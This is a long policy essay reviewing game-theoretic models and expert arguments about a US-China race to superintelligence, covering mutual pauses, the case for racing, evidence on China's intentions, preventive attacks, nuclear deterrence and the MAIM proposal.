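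### A model with four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Edward Roussel and colleagues, examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to pause or race, and their decisions depend on four quantities:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is the front-runner's lead in things such as compute, research and wealth.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where a state does equally well if its rival wins safely, to 1, where a safe loser gets nothing.
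- **The cost of lost control (C)** compares this disaster with a safe win, which is worth 1. At C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** determines how much luck affects who wins.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so its AI causes no disaster if it wins. A racing state has a safety level s of 0.85, which means a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. A safe loser receives 1 − W.

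If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

At parity, a state's chance of winning, P, is 50%. If it races while the other state pauses, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.2, B is 0.75, and the state's chance of winning rises to 68%.

Suppose the states are at parity and W = 1. If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone has a 68% chance of getting 0.85 − 0.15C, so it expects about 0.577 − 0.102C. The two expected payoffs are equal when C is about 0.76. Above that value, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses.

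If its rival races, a state that pauses has a 32% chance of winning safely and an expected payoff of about 0.321 − 0.102C. If it races as well, its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C. The two payoffs are equal when C is about 2.16, and above that value a state pauses whatever its rival does.

The table gives a state's expected payoff at three values of C:

| | C = 0.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
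| Both states pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Both states race | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Result | Both race | Trust game | Both pause |

In the trust game, the trust a state needs to pause falls quickly as C rises. At C = 1, a state will pause only if it is at least about 70% confident that its rival will too. The threshold is about 30% at C = 1.5 and about 6% at C = 2.

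The general thresholds for a state that would win with probability P if both made the same choice are

C = (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

when its rival pauses, and

C = (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

when its rival races.

Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds at parity from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 0.23 and 1.22. A state with less to lose from a rival's safe victory will pause to avoid a less harmful disaster. Governments could reduce W by sharing the benefits of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that winning would bring a decisive advantage, so W may already be below 1.

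The fourth outcome, in which only the laggard races, occurs when one state is ahead. Suppose W = 1 and the front-runner would win 80% of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C is above about 0.27, the front-runner will pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard will not pause until C reaches about 1.81. Between these values, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 35%. A large lead can therefore make the front-runner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing.

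As in the earlier model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, racing is more attractive when luck matters less. Lowering σ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the thresholds at parity to about 1.59 and 8.86.

#### How far the thresholds can be trusted

Roussel and colleagues base their assumed 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Typical estimates of the chance of human extinction were closer to 5%. These estimates don't measure how much risk a racing government would add.

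The choice matters because the same number determines how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. When the risk rises from 5% to 30%, the threshold at parity for joining a mutual pause falls from about 1.21 to about 0.29, while the threshold for pausing alone rises from about 1.70 to about 3.06. A more dangerous race thus makes a state more willing to join a mutual pause but less willing to pause alone, because its racing rival would gain more speed.

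A more serious problem is that when both states "pause" in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence and wins, with no risk of disaster. This is closer to a race between two perfectly careful developers than to a moratorium, in which nobody would build superintelligence.

With a real halt, C would have to be higher for restraint to serve a state's interest. Suppose W = 1 and a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, the same as a mutual pause in the model. A state that raced while its rival had stopped completely would be certain to win, so its expected value would be 0.85 − 0.15C. It would prefer to stop too only if C exceeded about 2.33, compared with 0.76 in the original model.

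Stopping while a rival raced would never be in a state's interest, however large C was, because the rival would win and the risk of disaster would still be 15%. In the original model, pausing alone can make sense only because the state that pauses might still win, and would do so safely. If a moratorium means a complete halt, governments would need to place a higher value on avoiding disaster than the published thresholds, and also trust each other.

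Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, and the declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed that November. These are evidence of growing concern, but they don't show how much power a government would give up to reduce the risk.

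### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first appeared December 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that two rational countries will race no matter how severe the possible catastrophe. It models the moment when a country can deploy AGI. The first to deploy bears a cost I and has a probability π of keeping the system safe, in which case it wins a prize V. Otherwise, there is a catastrophe in which each country loses D.

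If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I.

The country that waits for its rival to deploy expects

−(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and each country would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Deploying first has an expected value of 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −200. Both are terrible, but deploying is better by 70. If each country would lose 10,000 instead, the values are −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying is still better by 70.

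For deployment to be worth more than zero, the prize would have to exceed

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

which is 262.5 when the catastrophe costs 1,000. A country would nevertheless deploy for any prize above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the prize needed to justify deployment rises while the prize that tempts a country to go first stays the same.

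A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. In the example, if the rival had only a 70% chance of deploying safely, waiting would be worth −300, and the advantage of going first would rise from 70 to 170. If catastrophe were also valued at −10,000, the advantage would be 1,070. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would slow the race. Such an accident might convince both governments that catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, and each might conclude that it could not leave deployment to the other.

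Tan proposes changing the payoffs. If both countries shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to deploy first. In the example, the leading country would wait until deployment benefited the two countries combined only if its rival were to receive about 49% of the prize. Alternatively, a regulator could make the first country deposit money that it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each country, which Tan acknowledges nobody could pay.

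### Why the results differ

Tan compares a world in which one country deploys with a world in which its rival does, but omits the option that neither deploys. In the example, that option would be worth 0 to each country, compared with −130 for deploying first. Adding it turns the example into a trust game, in which a country that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. A worse catastrophe would give it more reason to do so.

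Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons shows the same thing. A country that does not launch a nuclear attack can expect to survive if its rival doesn't either, so the expected destruction counts against attacking and does not cancel out. In Tan's nuclear formula, the prize needed to justify a first strike is the same as the prize needed to make deploying AGI worth more than zero.

The RAND model contains both results. When the rival keeps to the baseline pace, the shared cost can lead a country to do the same. When the rival accelerates, the cost no longer affects the country's choice, just as in Tan's model. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region describes a race already under way.

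The models that allow mutual restraint better describe the United States and China today. Building a superintelligence takes time, during which each government can look for signs that the other is racing and change course. Neither currently has to choose between deploying a finished system and watching the other deploy one within days. If China is not yet determined to race, the United States could cause a race by assuming that it is.

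Tan's model would fit better near the end of a race, if a government believed its rival was about to deploy and would not stop. Even then, the catastrophe cancels out only if the risk is the same no matter who deploys or when. If waiting gave researchers time to make the rival's system safer, the size of the catastrophe would again be a reason to wait.

Monitoring could keep governments out of that situation for a time. Tan expects a country would go back to weighing the risks of deployment if it could confirm that its rival was still far from being able to deploy. But if monitoring later revealed that the rival was almost ready, the country that was behind might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

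## The argument that one country must get there first

Many American politicians and technologists think the United States cannot afford restraint. They expect China to build superintelligence if America does not, and they expect whoever builds it first to dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in the essay *Situational Awareness*. It has four premises:

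- China is racing to superintelligence, or will start once it sees what the technology can do.
- The first country to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A Chinese victory would be far worse than an American one.
- The country in front can spend part of its lead on safety.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sums up the resulting strategy as "maximum acceleration" at home and "maximum denial" of chips and technology to Beijing.

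Aschenbrenner says that controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved problem, and warns that failure could be catastrophic. He thinks researchers can solve it, but that a country with a rival close behind would have too little time to do so. He therefore sees the danger of losing control as a reason to race harder, though people usually cite it as a reason not to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Only the order of these payoffs matters. Given this order, a country should race whatever it expects its rival to do. If one of the premises is false, the order may change.

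### How the argument reached the White House

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that his company could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies have also used the threat of China to oppose regulation. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

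In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. The commission wanted AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", MeriTalk reported. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI to armed forces. The recommendation had little immediate effect. Katzke and Futerman observed soon afterwards that most American policymakers still wanted a general technological lead over China rather than a race to superintelligence.

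The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative". But several of the president's advisers did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Under that definition, countries compete for customers with no fixed end point, which gives a government much less reason to take risks with safety than a race to build AGI first would.

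On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, President Trump said that America had to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", as ChinaTechNews reported in *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). In November he said that whoever won the race would win everything, according to the Egyptian newspaper El Watan (2026). In December he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, the Russian outlet Life.ru (2026) reported.

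Democrats have used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Joe Biden's farewell address, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and Senator Maria Cantwell's statement that "we want to win against China".

Companies that want contracts or looser rules have an interest in promoting this argument. That is a reason to check it carefully, but it could still be true.

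### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has made the most detailed case that China is not racing to build superintelligence. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that the leadership had not made it a national priority. They found a race between American companies, but no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

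China's policies support this reading. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with demographic change, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 2017 plan that alarmed Washington set a 2030 target of an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* puts that at about $190 billion, less than one forecast for the American market alone. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's compute into a single programme, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

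Chinese scholars give a similar account. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. This seems to conflict with the five-year plan of March 2026, in which the government undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Translation may explain part of the difference, since the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China can be in an arms race over drones and targeting without racing to AGI, and in the same collection Qi Haotian describes much fiercer competition over military AI, where both countries fear falling behind and neither is willing to look weak.

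The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have had much less money than their American rivals. According to Transformer, Zhipu had raised roughly $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

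Other signs of a race are also missing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that talent still moves between leading laboratories and countries and that many frontier models are open. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write in The Wire China that China has championed open-source AI at home and abroad, and by 2025 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were releasing the world's best open models. A country racing for a decisive advantage would probably not keep giving its models away.

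Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the Chinese government has also given more attention to the dangers of AI. A 2024 resolution drafted by Xi Jinping and other Politburo members proposed a system for overseeing AI security, and in February 2025 a government-backed association of Chinese experts published a framework for international cooperation against substantial AI risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a strong desire in China for such cooperation, including with the United States.

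The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in such a race either. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. The decision dismayed Washington's security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The administration later allowed sales of the more capable H200 under certain conditions. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. A government that believed superintelligence would soon decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, lists the looser controls among the political developments Aschenbrenner failed to foresee.

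Advocates of racing can answer that the sales were a mistake, and that public documents would look the same if China had a secret programme. Their argument also does not depend on China racing today. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI later, when the technology's power became obvious, and a country that waited for proof might then have too little time to respond. This premise is much stronger than the claim that China is already racing, for which the public evidence is poor. It is also a prediction about a decision that Beijing has yet to make and that American policy can affect.

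### How a false belief can start a race

Suppose the United States and China are in the trust game described earlier, in which each will hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. At first each puts that likelihood at 70%, so neither races. Then a mistaken intelligence report lowers Washington's estimate to 40%. The United States cuts safety rules, starts a crash programme and tries to block China's supply of chips. Officials in Beijing see this, lower their own estimate to 30% and start a crash programme too. American analysts now have real evidence that China is racing, and may conclude that the original report was right.

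Events like those in the middle of this story may already be happening. Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls on technology lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. American rhetoric about a race can also weaken those in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

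Wrongly believing that China is holding back could also do harm. The United States would lose part of its lead if it held back to reassure China after China had secretly decided to race. How a government should weigh the two errors depends on how valuable a lead is.

### Would the winner dominate?

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion to turn AGI into superintelligence quickly, and expects superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming economic and military power.

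Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that dominance may require a very large gap in AI capability. In their example, a country with AI at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Winning a war also takes large numbers of weapons. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so even a highly capable AI might need years to turn its designs into factories and drones.

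Rivals can also stop the gap from growing, most quickly by theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest would protect a company's model weights against a top-priority operation by a powerful state. In 2025 experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3, and no quick fix would have taken them to level 4 or 5. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is weak, and writes that the laboratories are handing China the key secrets of AGI "on a silver platter".

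A laboratory can also train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation that requires only ordinary access to the better model. In July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would investigate whether Chinese companies were doing this with American models, the news agency IANS reported in *US Ahead of China in AI* (2026). Even without copying, followers can save money by avoiding the leader's failed experiments. *The Great AI Game*, by researchers at the Austrian institute oiip, notes that open models have repeatedly caught up with the most advanced models within months. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union followed the United States to the atomic bomb.

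Advocates of racing reasonably reply that a stolen model is of limited use without chips. China has fewer advanced chips, so it could run fewer copies of the same model and would make slower progress with them. Better security could also make theft harder, and AI may help provide it. During an intelligence explosion, a model stolen a few months earlier might already be far out of date.

But a faster intelligence explosion also makes loss of control more likely, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country has a decisive advantage only if its AI still obeys it. Theft is another problem for the racers, because until American laboratories are secure, China could steal any advance they make.

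### Who would hold power after an American victory?

Many who favor racing think the worst outcome would be a world under permanent Chinese control. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power indefinitely, and Rendall and colleagues call this a reasonable fear. Such a government could use AI to watch everyone, manipulate opinion and crush any revolt. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk" of AI.

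A government can fear this outcome without disliking its rival's politics, because any foreign power with a decisive advantage would be a threat. The argument therefore applies equally to China. Chinese officials have no more reason to trust an American monopoly than Americans have to trust a Chinese one, and a public American campaign for global dominance further reduces their reason to trust it.

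An American monopoly could also threaten Americans. Rendall and colleagues warn that it could empower "internal dictators", and Katzke and Futerman's argument about coups, described earlier, supports this concern. Even a dictator normally depends on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can refuse to falsify an election, and workers can go on strike. Someone who controlled enough capable and obedient AI systems could replace these people, so their refusal would no longer matter. That person could be a president, a general, the head of an agency or the chief executive of the company that built the AI.

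A race would make this more likely, because the secrecy of a crash programme keeps legislators, courts and journalists from learning what the most powerful systems can do or whose orders they follow. The winners would also have to remain trustworthy after they win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a country could avoid misuse for years and then suffer it when its leaders or institutions changed.

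Supporters of racing can reply that the United States has elections, independent courts and several competing laboratories, while China is a one-party state, so lasting dictatorship, though possible after an American victory, looks more likely after a Chinese one. This is plausible, so the premise holds in a weaker form. The weakening still matters when racing also raises the risk of losing control, as an invented example shows.

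Suppose that Americans value a free future at 100, any lasting dictatorship at 0 and losing control of the AI at −100, and that a Chinese victory would certainly bring dictatorship. Without a race, there is a 10% chance that someone loses control. If nobody does, the United States has a 50% chance of being first. An American race raises these figures to 20% and 70%. If an American victory always preserved freedom, racing would be worth 36 and restraint 35. If it preserved freedom only 80% of the time and otherwise led to dictatorship, racing would be worth 24.8 and restraint 26. The results are deliberately close, but they show how the risk of dictatorship at home can change the answer even when a rival's victory is much more likely to bring one.

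People in other countries may also see the choice differently. The post *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that American advocates of racing tend either to assume that their country's values are better than other countries' or to leave aside what would be good for anyone else.

### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that only a "healthy lead" would give democracies enough margin for error while superintelligence emerged. He says the leading country could use part of its lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment and put more effort into alignment. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, since a team far ahead can take more precautions than one with a rival close behind.

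Racers also argue that safety research improves as AI does. Researchers cannot be sure that methods tested on weak models will work on strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. On this view, slowing down early would waste time, because the most useful safety work is possible only when AGI is near.

Postponing safety work saves time overall only if the work goes faster later. Suppose a country gains six months by postponing six months of safety work. If the work takes just as long later, doing it uses up the whole gain. If better AI lets researchers finish it in two months, the country keeps four months of the gain.

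Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that safety work would speed up enough. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it for safety work, before a more powerful one replaces it. Much of the necessary work is political, such as passing laws, keeping AGI away from criminals and persuading a defeated rival not to go to war, and better AI will not speed this work up very much.

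They also borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a "safety range", the highest capability it can handle safely, and a "capability frontier", the highest it has reached. Danger begins when the frontier moves beyond the range. Tests can show a developer that this is about to happen, but that helps only if the developer can stop. Competition makes stopping harder, so a race can deprive much safety research of its value even if the research goes well.

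A government would also have to choose to slow down, and recent American behaviour is not encouraging. In early 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting department targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff. In August 2026 Trump said that the United States was "way ahead" of China and that he wanted regulation that would let American companies keep leading, according to Prokerala's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown the next month, Trump answered that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). If the American lead really is large, this was a chance to give up some of it by slowing down.

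Supporters of racing can answer that the most dangerous moment has not arrived, and that a future president might act differently. They can also point out that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who all lead companies in the race, supported the September call. But a country in the lead will always be tempted to wait a little longer. It cannot be sure how large its lead is, and theft could erase that lead overnight.

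Aschenbrenner would also use a lead to bargain from a position of strength. The United States would offer or impose an international system to stop the spread of superintelligence, with itself in charge. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work. China would first have to let the United States reach superintelligence without launching a preventive attack. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. Washington would also have to care enough about safety to use its power for that purpose.

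### If the rival might race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these objections to change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is so dangerous, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate. Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, so a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing.

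Their numbers may still overstate the benefits of racing. A country that races alone also runs a greater risk of losing control, which would push its payoff below 3 and turn the situation into a trust game. If the winner cannot dominate, a country that holds back while its rival races should lose less than they assume, but they leave its payoff at 0. If that payoff were above 1, a country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did.

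Under these payoffs, however, a country that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The best remaining argument for racing is that if China is certain to race, most of the danger will exist whatever the United States does, and American restraint would only make a Chinese victory more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race in that case, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. They reply that no government can be certain of its rival's choice, and that each can influence that choice through threats and agreements.

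A government that fears a Chinese race can also prepare for one without starting it. Aschenbrenner recommends securing the laboratories, which would protect an American lead if China raced and would do little to provoke China if it did not. Cutting safety rules to save a few months is much harder to justify while those laboratories remain open to theft, because China could steal the resulting model with any dangerous flaws the skipped tests would have found.

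## How a race could lead to sabotage or war

A country that is behind in a race to AGI can try to stop the country in front, for example by hacking its laboratories, cutting off its supply of chips or bombing its data centres. Such an attack is preventive when it aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong to resist later. Analysts disagree about how likely a preventive attack is, partly because they disagree about how much power AGI would bring.

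### From competition to attack

Uncertainty about who is ahead could lead to war. AI systems are difficult to count, and Rendall and colleagues warn that hackers may also have penetrated one side's military systems without its knowledge. That side would overestimate its own strength, and both countries could then go to war expecting to win.

Uncertainty becomes more dangerous when a government also fears a sudden shift in power. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop deterrence doctrines and begin military talks. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, warns AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in an essay in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A government that thinks its chance to act will soon disappear has little time to check its intelligence or let diplomacy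 work.

RAND saw signs of this in exercises about how the American government should respond to a newly developed AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants recommended a more aggressive response if they thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage. This response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists an attacker's possible targets as data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models and the people who build them. The methods range from hacking to assassination and missile strikes, and governments have used or considered nearly all of them against nuclear programmes. Some cost so little that a government might try them even with a small chance of success.

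### Why the future winner's promise is hard to believe

The front-runner could try to prevent an attack by promising not to exploit its future power. But it would have little reason to keep that promise once nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a deal.

Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have a 50% chance of taking everything and would lose 10 in the fighting, so war would be worth 40 to each. Once the front-runner has superintelligence, it would have a 95% chance of winning, so war would be worth 85 to the front-runner and −5 to the laggard.

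To keep the peace today, the front-runner could promise the laggard a permanent share of 40 and keep 60 for itself. But once it had superintelligence, it could demand everything, and the laggard would give in rather than fight. If the laggard foresees this, it attacks now. The war leaves the front-runner with 40 instead of 60, and the laggard with no more than the share it was promised.

Nuclear weapons make this war much less attractive. If fighting did 60 worth of damage to each side, war now would be worth −10 to the laggard, which would do better to lose everything in dispute peacefully. It would choose war only if it feared something worse than that loss, such as permanent subjugation. If subjugation is worth −100 and the laggard otherwise keeps its half, war is better if it thinks the chance of subjugation is above 40%.

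Sabotage can be justified with much less certainty of subjugation. If it means a loss of 5 but halves the chance of subjugation, it is worthwhile once that chance exceeds about 7%. If the sabotage also carries a 10% risk of starting a nuclear war, the threshold rises only to about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government that would never choose war might still take actions that could lead to one.

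Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might eventually help countries make binding commitments, but that help would come too late for a country deciding whether to attack before AGI exists. To reassure such a country, the front-runner would have to give up some of its power in advance, for instance by sharing the technology or control over it.

### How likely a preventive attack is

States have often considered preventive attacks without carrying them out. After the Second World War the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites both cases as evidence that fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider extreme measures. Neither attack happened, even though nuclear weapons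 were already known to work.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found that a country is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This makes sense because a country with AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have new weapons, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly has to risk war over a technology that may never work as feared.

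Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate the programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

China may also prefer to let American companies do the expensive work. Mueller describes a strategy in which China steals the results and tries to put them to better use. Under that strategy, an attack would destroy something China hoped to copy. Doubts in China about larger language models also give Beijing less reason to attack.

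All of these reasons would weaken if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Mueller draws a similar lesson from Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. The low estimates therefore apply best while governments remain unsure what AGI can do.

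### Taiwan

TSMC's factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that Nvidia and other American companies design. If China blockaded or invaded Taiwan, American laboratories would lose much of their supply of new chips.

An attack on Taiwan would reduce China's chip supply too, but American export controls, which are meant to keep China behind, already limit what it can buy. The controls may therefore reduce what China would lose by attacking. A blockade would still be a poor way to stop an American project that was close to success, because the laboratories would keep the chips they already had. It would make more sense to a government that expected the race to last for years.

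A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mueller notes that either country might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce it. In the same collection, James Fearon worries that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. He thinks the United States could make those forces much harder to find by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more chips in the United States, which would reduce the damage from losing Taiwan's factories.

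### Nuclear deterrence and shorter decisions

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. AI-enabled weapons that could find submarines or stop every missile would remove that ability. A country that had them could threaten its rival without fear of retaliation, a position Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly".

Fearon thinks a disarming attack is very unlikely to succeed. It would have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37%.

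The defender could make the attack harder still by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or moving its submarines into large inland lakes. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons smuggled into the country or carried by underwater drones.

Fearon compares the situation with that of North Korea. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, and its population is 7% as large, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Similarly, a country that became enormously rich through AGI could not safely conquer any well-armed nuclear rival, so the rival would have much less reason to attack before AGI arrived.

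This is the strongest reason to doubt that AGI would bring a decisive advantage, but it does not remove the risk of war. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken a country's existing nuclear forces, and that efforts to restore them could lead to an expensive and dangerous arms race. In a crisis, each side might also fear that the other was about to strike first. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack if it thought its rival would soon be capable of a successful first strike, even if such a strike was impossible.

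Fearon also leaves aside the danger of AI that acts on its own. China's nuclear weapons might deter an American president from attacking, but they would not stop an American laboratory from losing control of its AI. China could therefore have a reason to sabotage a reckless American project even if its arsenal were perfectly secure.

AI could also give leaders less time to decide. Brundage describes a "flash war", named after the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people understand what is happening. Rendall and colleagues fear that governments could delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet "dead hand" system set a precedent for automation, and a weaker state that was losing ground might find delegation attractive.

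Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But that evidence comes from wars in which people made the decisions, so it is less reassuring about conflicts between automated systems.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would threaten to disable any rival project that tried to achieve dominance through AI, so no state would start one.

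Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival could not safely ignore such a project, because its makers might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control of it, which could let them dominate everyone else.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states should above all deter recursive self-improvement by a large population of AIs, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". It gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

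States could respond by climbing a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. They spy on a developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. They secretly damage training runs, make chips fail more often or steal model weights.
3. They openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, or delete code.
4. They physically attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. They attack many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

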